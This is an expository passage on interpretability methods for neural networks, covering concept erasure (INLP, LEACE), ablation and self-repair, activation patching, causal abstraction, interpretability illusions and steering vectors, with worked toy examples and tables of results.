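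Removing one classifier's direction is usually not enough to erase a cue. Suppose two activations average (1, 1) for cat shapes and (−1, −1) for elephant shapes, and the second has twice the noise variance of the first. A good linear classifier gives the first more weight, with w = (2, 1). Projecting out w moves the cat average to (−0.2, 0.4) and the elephant average to (0.2, −0.4). The averages still differ, so a new classifier can partly recover the shape.

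In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict a cue, project out the direction it uses, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common class. They call this iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. They used 35 rounds to remove gender from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

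INLP can also remove far more than it needs to. In the example with two activations, a second round would delete the only remaining dimension, along with any other information in it. *LEACE* (2023) avoids this by proving that a cue is linearly erased exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the cue. The proof relies on the loss being convex, so a linear classifier's average loss over the activations for one cue value is at least its loss at their average. If these averages are all the same, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess.

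For a cue with two values, let δ be the difference between the class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together. The LEACE edit is then

h′ = h − [u·(h − μ) / (u·δ)] δ, with u = Σ⁻¹δ.

In the example, u points along (2, 1), the same direction as the classifier's weights, but the edit moves each point along δ, the line joining the two averages. Both averages therefore land on (0, 0), and one dimension remains. Among edits that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant, this one equalizes the averages with the smallest mean squared change. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that when the activations are standardized and uncorrelated, the edit reduces to projecting out δ. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that this simpler projection, removing one mean-difference direction, hid gender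 from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the embedding less.

The two algorithms can support different conclusions about the same network. *LEACE* compared them on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, by erasing 18 part-of-speech categories from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. Even after INLP, a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common category. Erasure damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so an experimenter who used only INLP might have looked in the wrong layer for BERT's use of part of speech.

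LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the sample used to fit it, and it covers only linear classifiers. If an activation is −2 or +2 equally often for cats and always 0 for elephants, the two averages are equal and LEACE changes nothing, yet squaring the activation separates the classes perfectly. The later layers of a network are nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe can't detect.

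### Erasing one of two cues that agree

Cues that agree in training are especially hard to erase separately. If every cat shape in the data comes with cat fur, the average activation for cat shapes is also the average for cat fur, and δ is the same for both cues. An eraser fitted to this data can't remove texture without removing shape. If the network then fails, the experimenter can't tell which missing cue caused the failure.

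A related problem arises when shape and texture agree in most pictures but not all. Suppose 90% of the pictures with cat fur show a cat's shape, but only 10% of those with elephant skin do. A readout that is +1 for a cat's shape and −1 for an elephant's averages 0.8 for cat fur and −0.8 for elephant skin. It predicts texture quite well, even though it encodes only shape. To equalize the two averages, the eraser must either destroy the shape readout or leave some texture information to offset it.

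In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for any two associated binary labels. They also applied LEACE to four vision networks and 85 pairs of facial attributes. In all four networks, the erased attribute remained detectable among images with the same value of the other attribute. Their alternative removes the difference in averages within each group, for example between cat fur and elephant skin among cat shapes only, so it requires some pictures of cats with elephant skin. Separating two cues inside the network therefore requires inputs in which the cues conflict, as a behavioral conflict test does.

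### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention on a cue should be complete, meaning that it fully removes the cue or changes it to the intended value, and selective, meaning that it leaves other information intact. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured completeness and selectivity in BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock" based on whether the subject, "boy", is singular. They edited the subject's grammatical number inside BERT and checked whether the number of the other noun, "keys", survived.

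To judge each edit, they trained separate validation probes on different sentences, chosen so that the two numbers were statistically independent. For removal, the ideal result is a probe that gives every value the same probability. With k possible values,

completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) × distance from the uniform distribution,

where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 90%, the distance is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's prediction for the other noun, as a share of the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that does nothing, and is therefore perfectly selective, still scores badly.

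They compared two methods that remove the subject's number, INLP and RLACE, with methods that change it from singular to plural or the reverse. AlterRep does this with the same classifiers as INLP, but moves the activations to the other side of each classifier's boundary. FGSM follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe. These are the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

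| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | remove | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | change, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | change, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective, and no method did well on both measures in every layer. AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, but nonlinear methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, possibly because BERT encodes number less linearly there.

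The low scores for removal may partly result from the measurement, as Canby and colleagues suggest. The subject of an English sentence is either singular or plural, so the validation probes had never been trained on anything like the erased activations. Their confident predictions may therefore be errors rather than evidence that number information remained. This explanation doesn't vindicate removal as a method, though, because BERT's later layers weren't trained on such activations either.

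Erasing a cue completely at one layer also doesn't ensure that it stays gone. Davies and Khakzar point out that probes can often recover a cue from later layers after INLP has removed it from an earlier one. *LEACE* addresses this with "concept scrubbing", which erases the cue at every layer. Because every edit changes the activations that follow, it fits the erasers in layer order, each on activations produced with the earlier erasers already applied.

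### When removing something changes nothing

A null result is weak evidence that a network doesn't rely on a cue. The simplest reason is redundancy. If two activations both carry the shape and the output depends on the larger one, removing either has no effect, but removing both eliminates the shape completely. Testing parts one at a time misses this. Dhawan ranked the fly network's 604 connections by the effect of removing each one, then counted how many of the top-ranked ones were enough to reproduce the network's responses with the rest set to zero. The median was 320.

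In language models, later components may also change what they do after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines a score, or logit, for every possible next word. This lets researchers calculate a layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the most likely word.

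If nothing else changed, ablating a layer would lower that logit by the layer's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of each attention layer, which moves information between words, with its output on other prompts, and the logit fell by much less. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Other late layers, which normally lower the most likely word's logit, lowered it less. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensation.

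They illustrate the problem with a small model in which the output is y = x + f(x, u) and x normally equals the input u. In one version, x normally supplies the whole output because f is 0 when x equals u, but f becomes u if x is set to 0. In another, f is always −x, so it cancels x's contribution. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both versions. An ablation that doesn't change the output therefore can't show whether the ablated part has a backup or makes no difference.

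In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) on ordinary text and found self-repair across several model families. They define self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from word to word, and the logit sometimes rose after the ablation.

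Some of this repair occurs because the model divides the running total by a measure of its size before calculating the logits. Suppose the total contributes 10 to a word's score and the divisor is 5, for a logit of 2. Removing a head that contributes 1 would lower the logit to 1.8. But if removing it also shrinks the divisor to 4.7, the logit is 1.91, which reverses more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. For the words that one head helped most, ablating it shrank the divisor in 91% of cases with random replacement, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. They recommend either holding the divisor fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

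Another part may come from how layers normally interact. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output pointed in the direction of what was missing, especially early in the network. They caution that this compensation may have a separate cause, since removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

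Self-repair was incomplete on average in both of the earlier studies, so ablation usually still shows some effect. Self-repair is a more serious problem for measuring how much a network relies on a cue, particularly when comparing parts with different amounts of backup. An experimenter who finds no effect should at least remove the suspected copies together and check whether later layers changed their contributions.

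### When removing something breaks the network

A large effect is also ambiguous, because almost any sufficiently large edit will make a network worse. In the fly model, Dhawan silenced eight cell types that are important for detecting motion in real flies. This largely destroyed the motion response in 40 of 50 trained copies. But those cell types also supply eight of the 34 inputs to the decoder that produces the final output, so the cause could be either the loss of motion detection or damage to the decoder's input.

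The usual control is to remove random directions, and *LEACE* reports results for this control in concept scrubbing. The table gives the prediction loss of three language models before and after erasing part-of-speech information at every layer. Loss is in bits per byte of text, and lower is better. SAL is an older linear eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between activations. The last row is the loss from guessing words by their frequency alone.

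| Intervention | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Random erasure had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the part-of-speech directions matter. The size of their effect is much less certain. SAL and LEACE target the same information, so the difference between their effects probably reflects SAL's damage to other things. LEACE may do such damage too. After LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than word frequencies alone would, and losing only part of speech shouldn't make a model predict that badly.

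The random control is also weak because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the edit. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 17 random directions contain on average only 0.4% of the variance, while directions that predict part of speech may contain much more. A stricter control would move the activations the same distance in random directions. Such controls are worth running even when the target seems precise, because Davies and Khakzar cite cases in which removing random parts of a network had a similar effect to removing the parts supposedly responsible for a behavior.

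The experimenter can also check that the output is still coherent. *LEACE* notes that applying INLP to several layers of a language model turns its output into gibberish, which is not evidence that the model relied on the erased cue. A maze agent that has lost only the cheese cue should still walk through corridors, perhaps to the usual corner, instead of bumping into walls. For an image classifier, the most informative test may be a conflict image. If erasing texture changes the answer for a cat with elephant skin from "elephant" to "cat", the network has probably lost texture and kept shape. If the answer becomes "bottle", the edit has probably damaged both.

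## Activation patching: swapping in activations from another input

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations on one input with those from a run on another input, whereas ablation replaces them with an uninformative value. The experimenter chooses two inputs that differ in one cue. To test for texture, the first might be a photograph of a cat and the second the same photograph with elephant skin in place of the fur. If the network relies on texture through the patched activations, its answer on the first photograph should move toward "elephant".

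Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure for a language model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one part, such as a layer.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run.

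If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that part is probably important for recalling the location.

The usual measure of a patch is how much of the difference between the two ordinary runs it reproduces. Let x be the input whose run the experimenter alters, x′ the input that supplies the replacement, and m a number that summarizes the output, such as the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "elephant". Then

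recovery = [m(x; h ← h(x′)) − m(x)] / [m(x′) − m(x)].

Suppose m is 4 for the ordinary cat, −2 for the cat with elephant skin, and 1 for the patched run. Recovery is (1 − 4)/(−2 − 4) = 0.5, so the patch has half the effect of changing the texture in the image. Recovery can be negative or greater than 1 because different parts of a network may push the output in opposite directions. Recovery is unreliable when the two inputs produce nearly the same output, because the denominator is then close to zero.

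Researchers also count how often the patch changes the answer, which is a stricter test. In the example, the answer becomes "elephant" only when recovery exceeds two thirds, so the count would miss a part that transmits half of the effect.

### Patching a cue in and patching it out

An experimenter can patch between the same two inputs in either direction. To patch the cue in, they run the network on the input without the cue and insert activations from the input with it. This tests whether those activations are sufficient to produce the cue's effect. To patch the cue out, they run the network on the input with the cue and insert activations from the input without it, which tests whether the replaced activations were necessary for the effect. When the input without the cue is a noisy version of the other, researchers often call patching the cue in "denoising" and patching it out "noising".

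The two tests can give different results if the cue reaches the output by more than one path. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, are both 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. The table shows the recovery from patching only h₁ in three networks that combine h₁ and h₂ differently.

| Output | Patching h₁ in | Patching h₁ out |
|---|---|---|
| the larger of h₁ and h₂ | 1 | 0 |
| the smaller of h₁ and h₂ | 0 | 1 |
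| the average of h₁ and h₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first network either path is enough, so h₁ is sufficient but not necessary. The second network needs both paths to produce the output, which makes h₁ necessary but not sufficient. An experimenter who patched in only one direction would conclude that h₁ is irrelevant in one of these networks. The first network also shows an advantage of patching over ablation. Ablating h₁ would leave the output unchanged because the other path serves as a backup, but patching h₁ in shows that it can carry the cue's whole effect.

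A patched run is also a cue conflict, created inside the network instead of in the input. Network B in the earlier toy example computes 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂, where h₁ is the shape and h₂ the texture. Patching h₂ from a picture of an elephant into a run on a picture of a cat gives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, or "elephant", the same output as for a cat with elephant skin. Patching doesn't require making such an image, so it avoids the artifacts of style transfer.

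However, patching may not create the intended conflict. Network D has a second copy of the shape, h₃, and computes 0.35h₁ + 0.35h₃ + 0.3h₂. Patching h₁ from an elephant into a cat gives −0.35 + 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.3. The two copies of the shape now conflict and cancel out, so the texture determines the answer.

If the experimenter doesn't already know which activations carry which cue, the two inputs should differ in only one cue, as in an input intervention. Such pairs are easier to make in a maze, where researchers can move the cheese and then resample the activations of the channels that respond to it.

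### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching can test what specific role activations play, as well as whether they matter. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses patches, which it calls interchange interventions, to test whether part of a network plays the same role as a variable in a simple causal model.

Their introductory example is a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. If some location L in the network holds S, then patching L should have the same effect as changing S in the causal model. For the input (1, 2, 3), with L patched from a run on (4, 5, 6), the causal model predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the sum of all three digits, the output would be 15, and if it had no influence, the output would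 stay at 6. The output therefore shows whether L contributes to the computation and what it contributes.

If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location that holds z, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. Each of its variables corresponds to a set of activations, and changing the variable has the same effect as changing those activations. With ten possible digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so testing every pair is feasible. For larger problems, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that produce the answer the causal model predicts.

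Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, the language model from the erasure experiments, after training it to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences contained words such as "every", "some" and "not". BERT got 88.5% of new examples right, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, got 46.3%. The causal model computes how matching phrases are related, for example that "odd idea" is narrower than "idea", and combines these relations into an answer. A patch should replace the relation between two phrases with one from another pair of sentences and leave everything else unchanged.

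Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and tried all million ordered pairs at each location they considered. They then looked for the largest group of examples within which every patch gave the predicted answer and at least one patch changed the answer. The groups were much larger for BERT than for the LSTM. Because the search picks out examples on which the hypothesis succeeds, a large group alone would be weak evidence. The comparison is more convincing because they searched both networks in the same way.

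The results depended heavily on where they patched. For the relation between the sentences' object phrases, the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of an adjective in the first sentence. Probes could predict the relation at nearly every location, but patches worked at only a few. This mismatch is the reverse of the one in the counting networks mentioned earlier.

### Following a visual cue through the layers

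If a patch at one location has no effect, information about the cue may have moved to another location. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) tracked this movement in image classifiers by patching the same image region at successive layers.

Wang and Lu trained two networks on each of two datasets with misleading cues. Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. UrbanCars contains pictures of urban and country cars with two such cues, the background and an object near the car. Each cue matches the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of the other. The networks were ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and exchanges information between them through attention.

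For each image, they made a second version that differed only in the cue. In UrbanCars, they removed the object and restored the background behind it. When the cue was the background, they replaced it with the opposite kind, so a waterbird on a lake would appear in front of a land scene. They kept a pair only if the change lowered the logit of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5. To patch the cue out, they ran the original image and, one layer at a time, replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the second version. They measured success by applying the recovery formula to the logit of the predicted class.

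The patch reproduced most of the effect of changing the image in early layers, but little of it in later ones. Wang and Lu call a cue "locked in" at the first layer where recovery falls to 0.2 or less and stays there for three consecutive layers. They also measured locality, the share of the total difference in activations between the two versions that lies at the cue's position. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the first layer tested to 1 at the last, and the range in brackets contains the middle half of the pairs.

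| Dataset | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in | Locality fell first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 (0.54–0.69) | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 (0.50–0.65) | 88.5% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 (0.57–0.75) | 79.6% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) | 82.9% |

After a median of 57% to 66% of the depth, patching the place where the cue had entered no longer undid its effect. The network still relied on the cue, because Wang and Lu had selected only pairs for which changing the cue in the image changed the output. The earlier layers had probably already copied information about the background into other positions, including those of the bird. Locality usually fell before recovery did, which fits this explanation, since it means that for a while the difference had spread but the original position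 still controlled most of the effect.

Controls support the link to the cue's position. Patching random regions of the same size didn't produce the pattern, and neither did replacing a background with another of the same kind. Enlarging the patched region delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it, so the measured depth of lock-in depends partly on the region's size.

The design of the networks also contributes. A vision transformer of this type computes its answer from the class token, an extra set of activations that belongs to no position in the image. Wang and Lu patched only image positions, so at the last layer their patch can't affect the answer, whatever the network has learned. That doesn't explain lock-in at 57% of the depth, but a patch that included the class token might have worked at later layers.

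ResNet-50 averages its final activations over all positions instead of using a class token, and computes the logits as weighted sums of those averages. If recovery is still 0.2 or less at the last layer, at least 80% of the background's effect on the logit must come from positions outside the background. When the background fills most of the picture, that is a large share to come from less than half the positions. Adding up the contributions from each position would check this directly.

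Wang and Lu also used the results to correct the classifiers. They trained a small module to reconstruct what the activations at the cue's position would have been without the cue, and a second module to choose which layer to correct for each image. On the combination of bird and background on which the networks were least accurate, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 93.8%, compared with 91.4% when they always corrected the best single layer. On UrbanCars, it rose from 47.7% to 77.3%, compared with 73.9% for the best single layer.

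When they applied the correction at each layer in turn, the layer where it worked best came before lock-in for 83% to 91% of the images. About 60% of the layers come before the typical lock-in point, so a layer picked at random would fall before lock-in about 60% of the time. The timing of lock-in is therefore informative, but the result is only about 23 to 31 percentage points above chance.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

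A patch can also succeed in a place that the network doesn't normally use. The risk is greatest when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole layer. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

h(x) + [v·h(x′) − v·h(x)] v,

so the component along v comes from x′ and everything else from x. To find a suitable direction, researchers often use distributed alignment search, which adjusts v until the patch has the desired effect on the output.

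Makelov and colleagues use a network that copies a number x to its output to show how activation patching can mislead. The network has three intermediate activations, h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. Only h₃ carries x to the output. They call h₁ disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

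Patching h₃ from x′ = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output. But patching along the direction halfway between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, turns the activations from (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This patch writes part of the difference in h₁ between the two inputs into h₂, where it affects the output. The output alone therefore doesn't distinguish this direction from h₃.

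They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about which name came first into the model's running total, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to select a name. An MLP layer between these two groups processes each word separately and seemed to contribute little. It has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later.

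Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differed only in whether Mary or John came first. A successful patch should make the later heads select the wrong name. The right answer is "Mary" in both sentences, so the recovery formula would divide by a number close to zero. They therefore measured how much the patch reduced the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" instead. A reduction of 100% means the two logits are equal on average.

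| What they patched | Reduction in Mary's advantage | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running total after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

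Patching the direction in the MLP layer had a considerable effect, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect also disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction, which the rest of the model can't use, was removed. Neither was true of the direction in the running total, where "disconnected" means the part that the three main name-selecting heads ignore.

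Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP patch activates a normally dormant pathway, and they call the result an "interpretability illusion". Alternatively, the MLP layer might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out, in which case patching one of them would reveal a real mechanism. The researchers consider this unlikely because they could find an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which should have destroyed any mechanism that training had produced.

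Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next layer, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. They try to show this with the copying network. Part of the h₃ direction is disconnected, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they remove that part, only 20% of the patch's effect remains, so the test would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

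This counterexample depends on how the remaining direction is scaled. That direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length of only 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling it restores the full effect, and the output is again 5. But the copying network doesn't support the test either. It has only one output, so the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the same remainder after rescaling and also passes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between genuine and dormant directions is artificial in this network, since rotating the three activations can exchange their roles. The argument therefore depends on the evidence from GPT-2.

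The two groups agree on the data there but not on what it means. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and changed about 4% of answers with a direction in the MLP layer and 70% with one in the running total. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything, so they see no illusion to explain. They also criticize the measure based on logits. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a reduction of about 50%, though the model's behavior has hardly changed. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so a part that consistently shifts the balance halfway matters even if it never changes the answer alone.

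Both readings count against the MLP layer as the place where GPT-2 handles the order of the names, but a researcher who looked only at logits would probably have concluded from the patch that it was. Counting changed answers would have prevented that mistake, but it doesn't always work. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that did change the answer, and the effect again vanished without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may only force one particular answer. This criticism of the second experiment is fair, but it doesn't apply to the first, which used new names, objects and sentence patterns for testing.

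The repeated experiment also shows that the result depends heavily on the size of the patched part. Patching a direction in the running total entering layer 8 changed about 11% of answers, compared with 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads and 69% in the running total leaving the layer. Patching any single head in the layer changed 0% of answers, so an experimenter who patched one head at a time would have missed the signal. Patching the two most important heads together changed less than 20%.

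Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in bottlenecks such as the running total, because every signal at a given word's position must pass through them. Patching the whole layer is also worthwhile, as is repeating the original patch without its disconnected part. If a direction has a much larger effect than the layer that contains it, the layer probably doesn't use that direction in ordinary runs.

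### When patches create unnatural activations

A dormant direction is one that ordinary inputs leave almost constant, so a patch that changes it produces off-distribution activations. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that patches routinely produce such activations, even though every value they copy comes from a real run.

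A patch can combine values that never occur together. Suppose the activations for cats fill a circle of radius r in a two-dimensional space. One cat lies at the far right, at (r, 0) from the center, and another at the top, at (0, r). Patching the first cat's first coordinate into the second cat's activations gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the center and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that repeatedly patching single coordinates will eventually produce a point outside any region except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also examined three common kinds of intervention on language models, including distributed alignment search, and each produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

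This divergence is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. It may also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of an activation and the patch produces an unusual value with the right sign. Grant and colleagues emphasize that whether the divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A patch might be good evidence that a direction controls the answer but poor evidence about how the next layer computes it.

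They construct a small network to show the harmful kind. It adds up three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative, and answers "A" if the sum is positive. Each class has two typical inputs:

| Class | Activations | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

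To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Both B inputs then produce the answer "A", so the intervention seems to work. For the second B input, the sum comes from the first hidden unit, which is also active for one of the natural A inputs. For the first B input, the sum comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input. That unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, and it becomes active because the intervention makes h₄ negative, which no natural input does. The experimenter would learn nothing from this case about how the network normally recognizes A.

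Such an intervention can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third possible answer, "C", and an extra activation that represents context. When this activation is between 0.75 and 1, the altered input produces "C", though no natural input would at that level. Tests with lower values would have missed this.

Their remedy applies when researchers train the direction they patch. Besides rewarding the right output, training penalizes patched activations that look unnatural. Let ĥ be the patched activations and h* the average of natural activations from inputs that really have the intended combination of cues. The penalty is

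½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*),

where the second term is smaller when the two point in similar directions. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty made the patched activations more natural without reducing the accuracy of the intervention.

In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained one version only on the output and another only on the penalty, which they limited to the directions that matter for the output. The penalty reduced the distance between the natural and patched distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99% in both versions. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes outside their training set. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the clearest benefit comes from a very simple task. Grant and colleagues note that more natural activations reduce the risk of activating a hidden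 pathway but do not rule it out.

The remedy has the same problem as concept erasure when the cues always agree in training. To patch elephant skin into a run on a cat, h* would have to be the average over real inputs with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, so the experimenter would still have to build conflict images.

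## Steering vectors: pushing activations along a direction

Steering adds the same vector αv to the activations on every input, whereas a patch copies values from one particular run. The multiplier α can make the change much larger than any that an ordinary input would cause.

A steering vector is usually the difference between two sets of activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) runs a language model on two prompts, records the activations at the same layer in both runs, and subtracts one set from the other. For texture, v would be the activations for a cat with elephant skin minus those for the same cat with fur. Mini and colleagues made vectors for the cheese and the top-right corner of a maze in a similar way.

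With a single pair, v also contains whatever else differs between the two inputs. The method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over many pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ [h(xᵢ with the cue) − h(xᵢ without it)].

Differences that vary from pair to pair tend to cancel out, but anything that always accompanies the cue stays in v. Concept erasure has the same problem with cues that agree.

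To measure the effect, the experimenter varies α and records the output. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used seven values of α from −1.5 to 1.5 on multiple-choice questions. At each α, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the desired behavior, and averaged the differences. They then fitted a straight line to these averages. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

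The earlier toy example shows why the range of α matters. In it, h₁ is the shape, h₂ is the texture, and network B computes 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂. An ordinary cat has activations (1, 1) and a cat with elephant skin has (1, −1), so v = (0, −2). Now add another network, J, which computes h₁ − max(0, −h₂ − 2). The second term is zero unless h₂ falls below −2, which no picture causes, so J ignores texture in every picture. The table shows what happens when αv is added to the ordinary cat's activations. A negative output means "elephant".

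| α | h₂ after steering | Output of B | Output of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 2.5 | −4 | −2.5 | −1 |

At α = 1, the steered activations are those of a real cat with elephant skin, and only B changes its answer. At α = 2.5, both networks answer "elephant", so an experimenter who tried only that value would wrongly conclude that J relies on texture.

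If adding v changes the behavior, v can control the output, but the network may not use v on ordinary inputs. Concluding that it does is much safer if v works at magnitudes that ordinary inputs produce, subtracting v has the opposite effect from adding it, random vectors of equal magnitude have much less effect, and erasing the same direction weakens the behavior. J would fail the magnitude test. It would also fail the erasure test, because setting h₂ to zero leaves its output at 1, while B's output drops from 1.0 to 0.3.

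### Vectors that steer the wrong way

Adding v can have different effects on different inputs, which is worth checking before asking whether a network uses v. Tan and colleagues steered two language models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 sets of questions, most of them about a personality trait or opinion. For several sets, the vector moved the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the inputs.

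The format of the questions was part of the cause. The desired answer was "A" as often as "B" in the data used to make each vector, yet many vectors worked better when it was one letter than when it was the other, and which letter worked better varied between datasets. Evidently, balancing the data doesn't keep such irrelevant cues from affecting the result.

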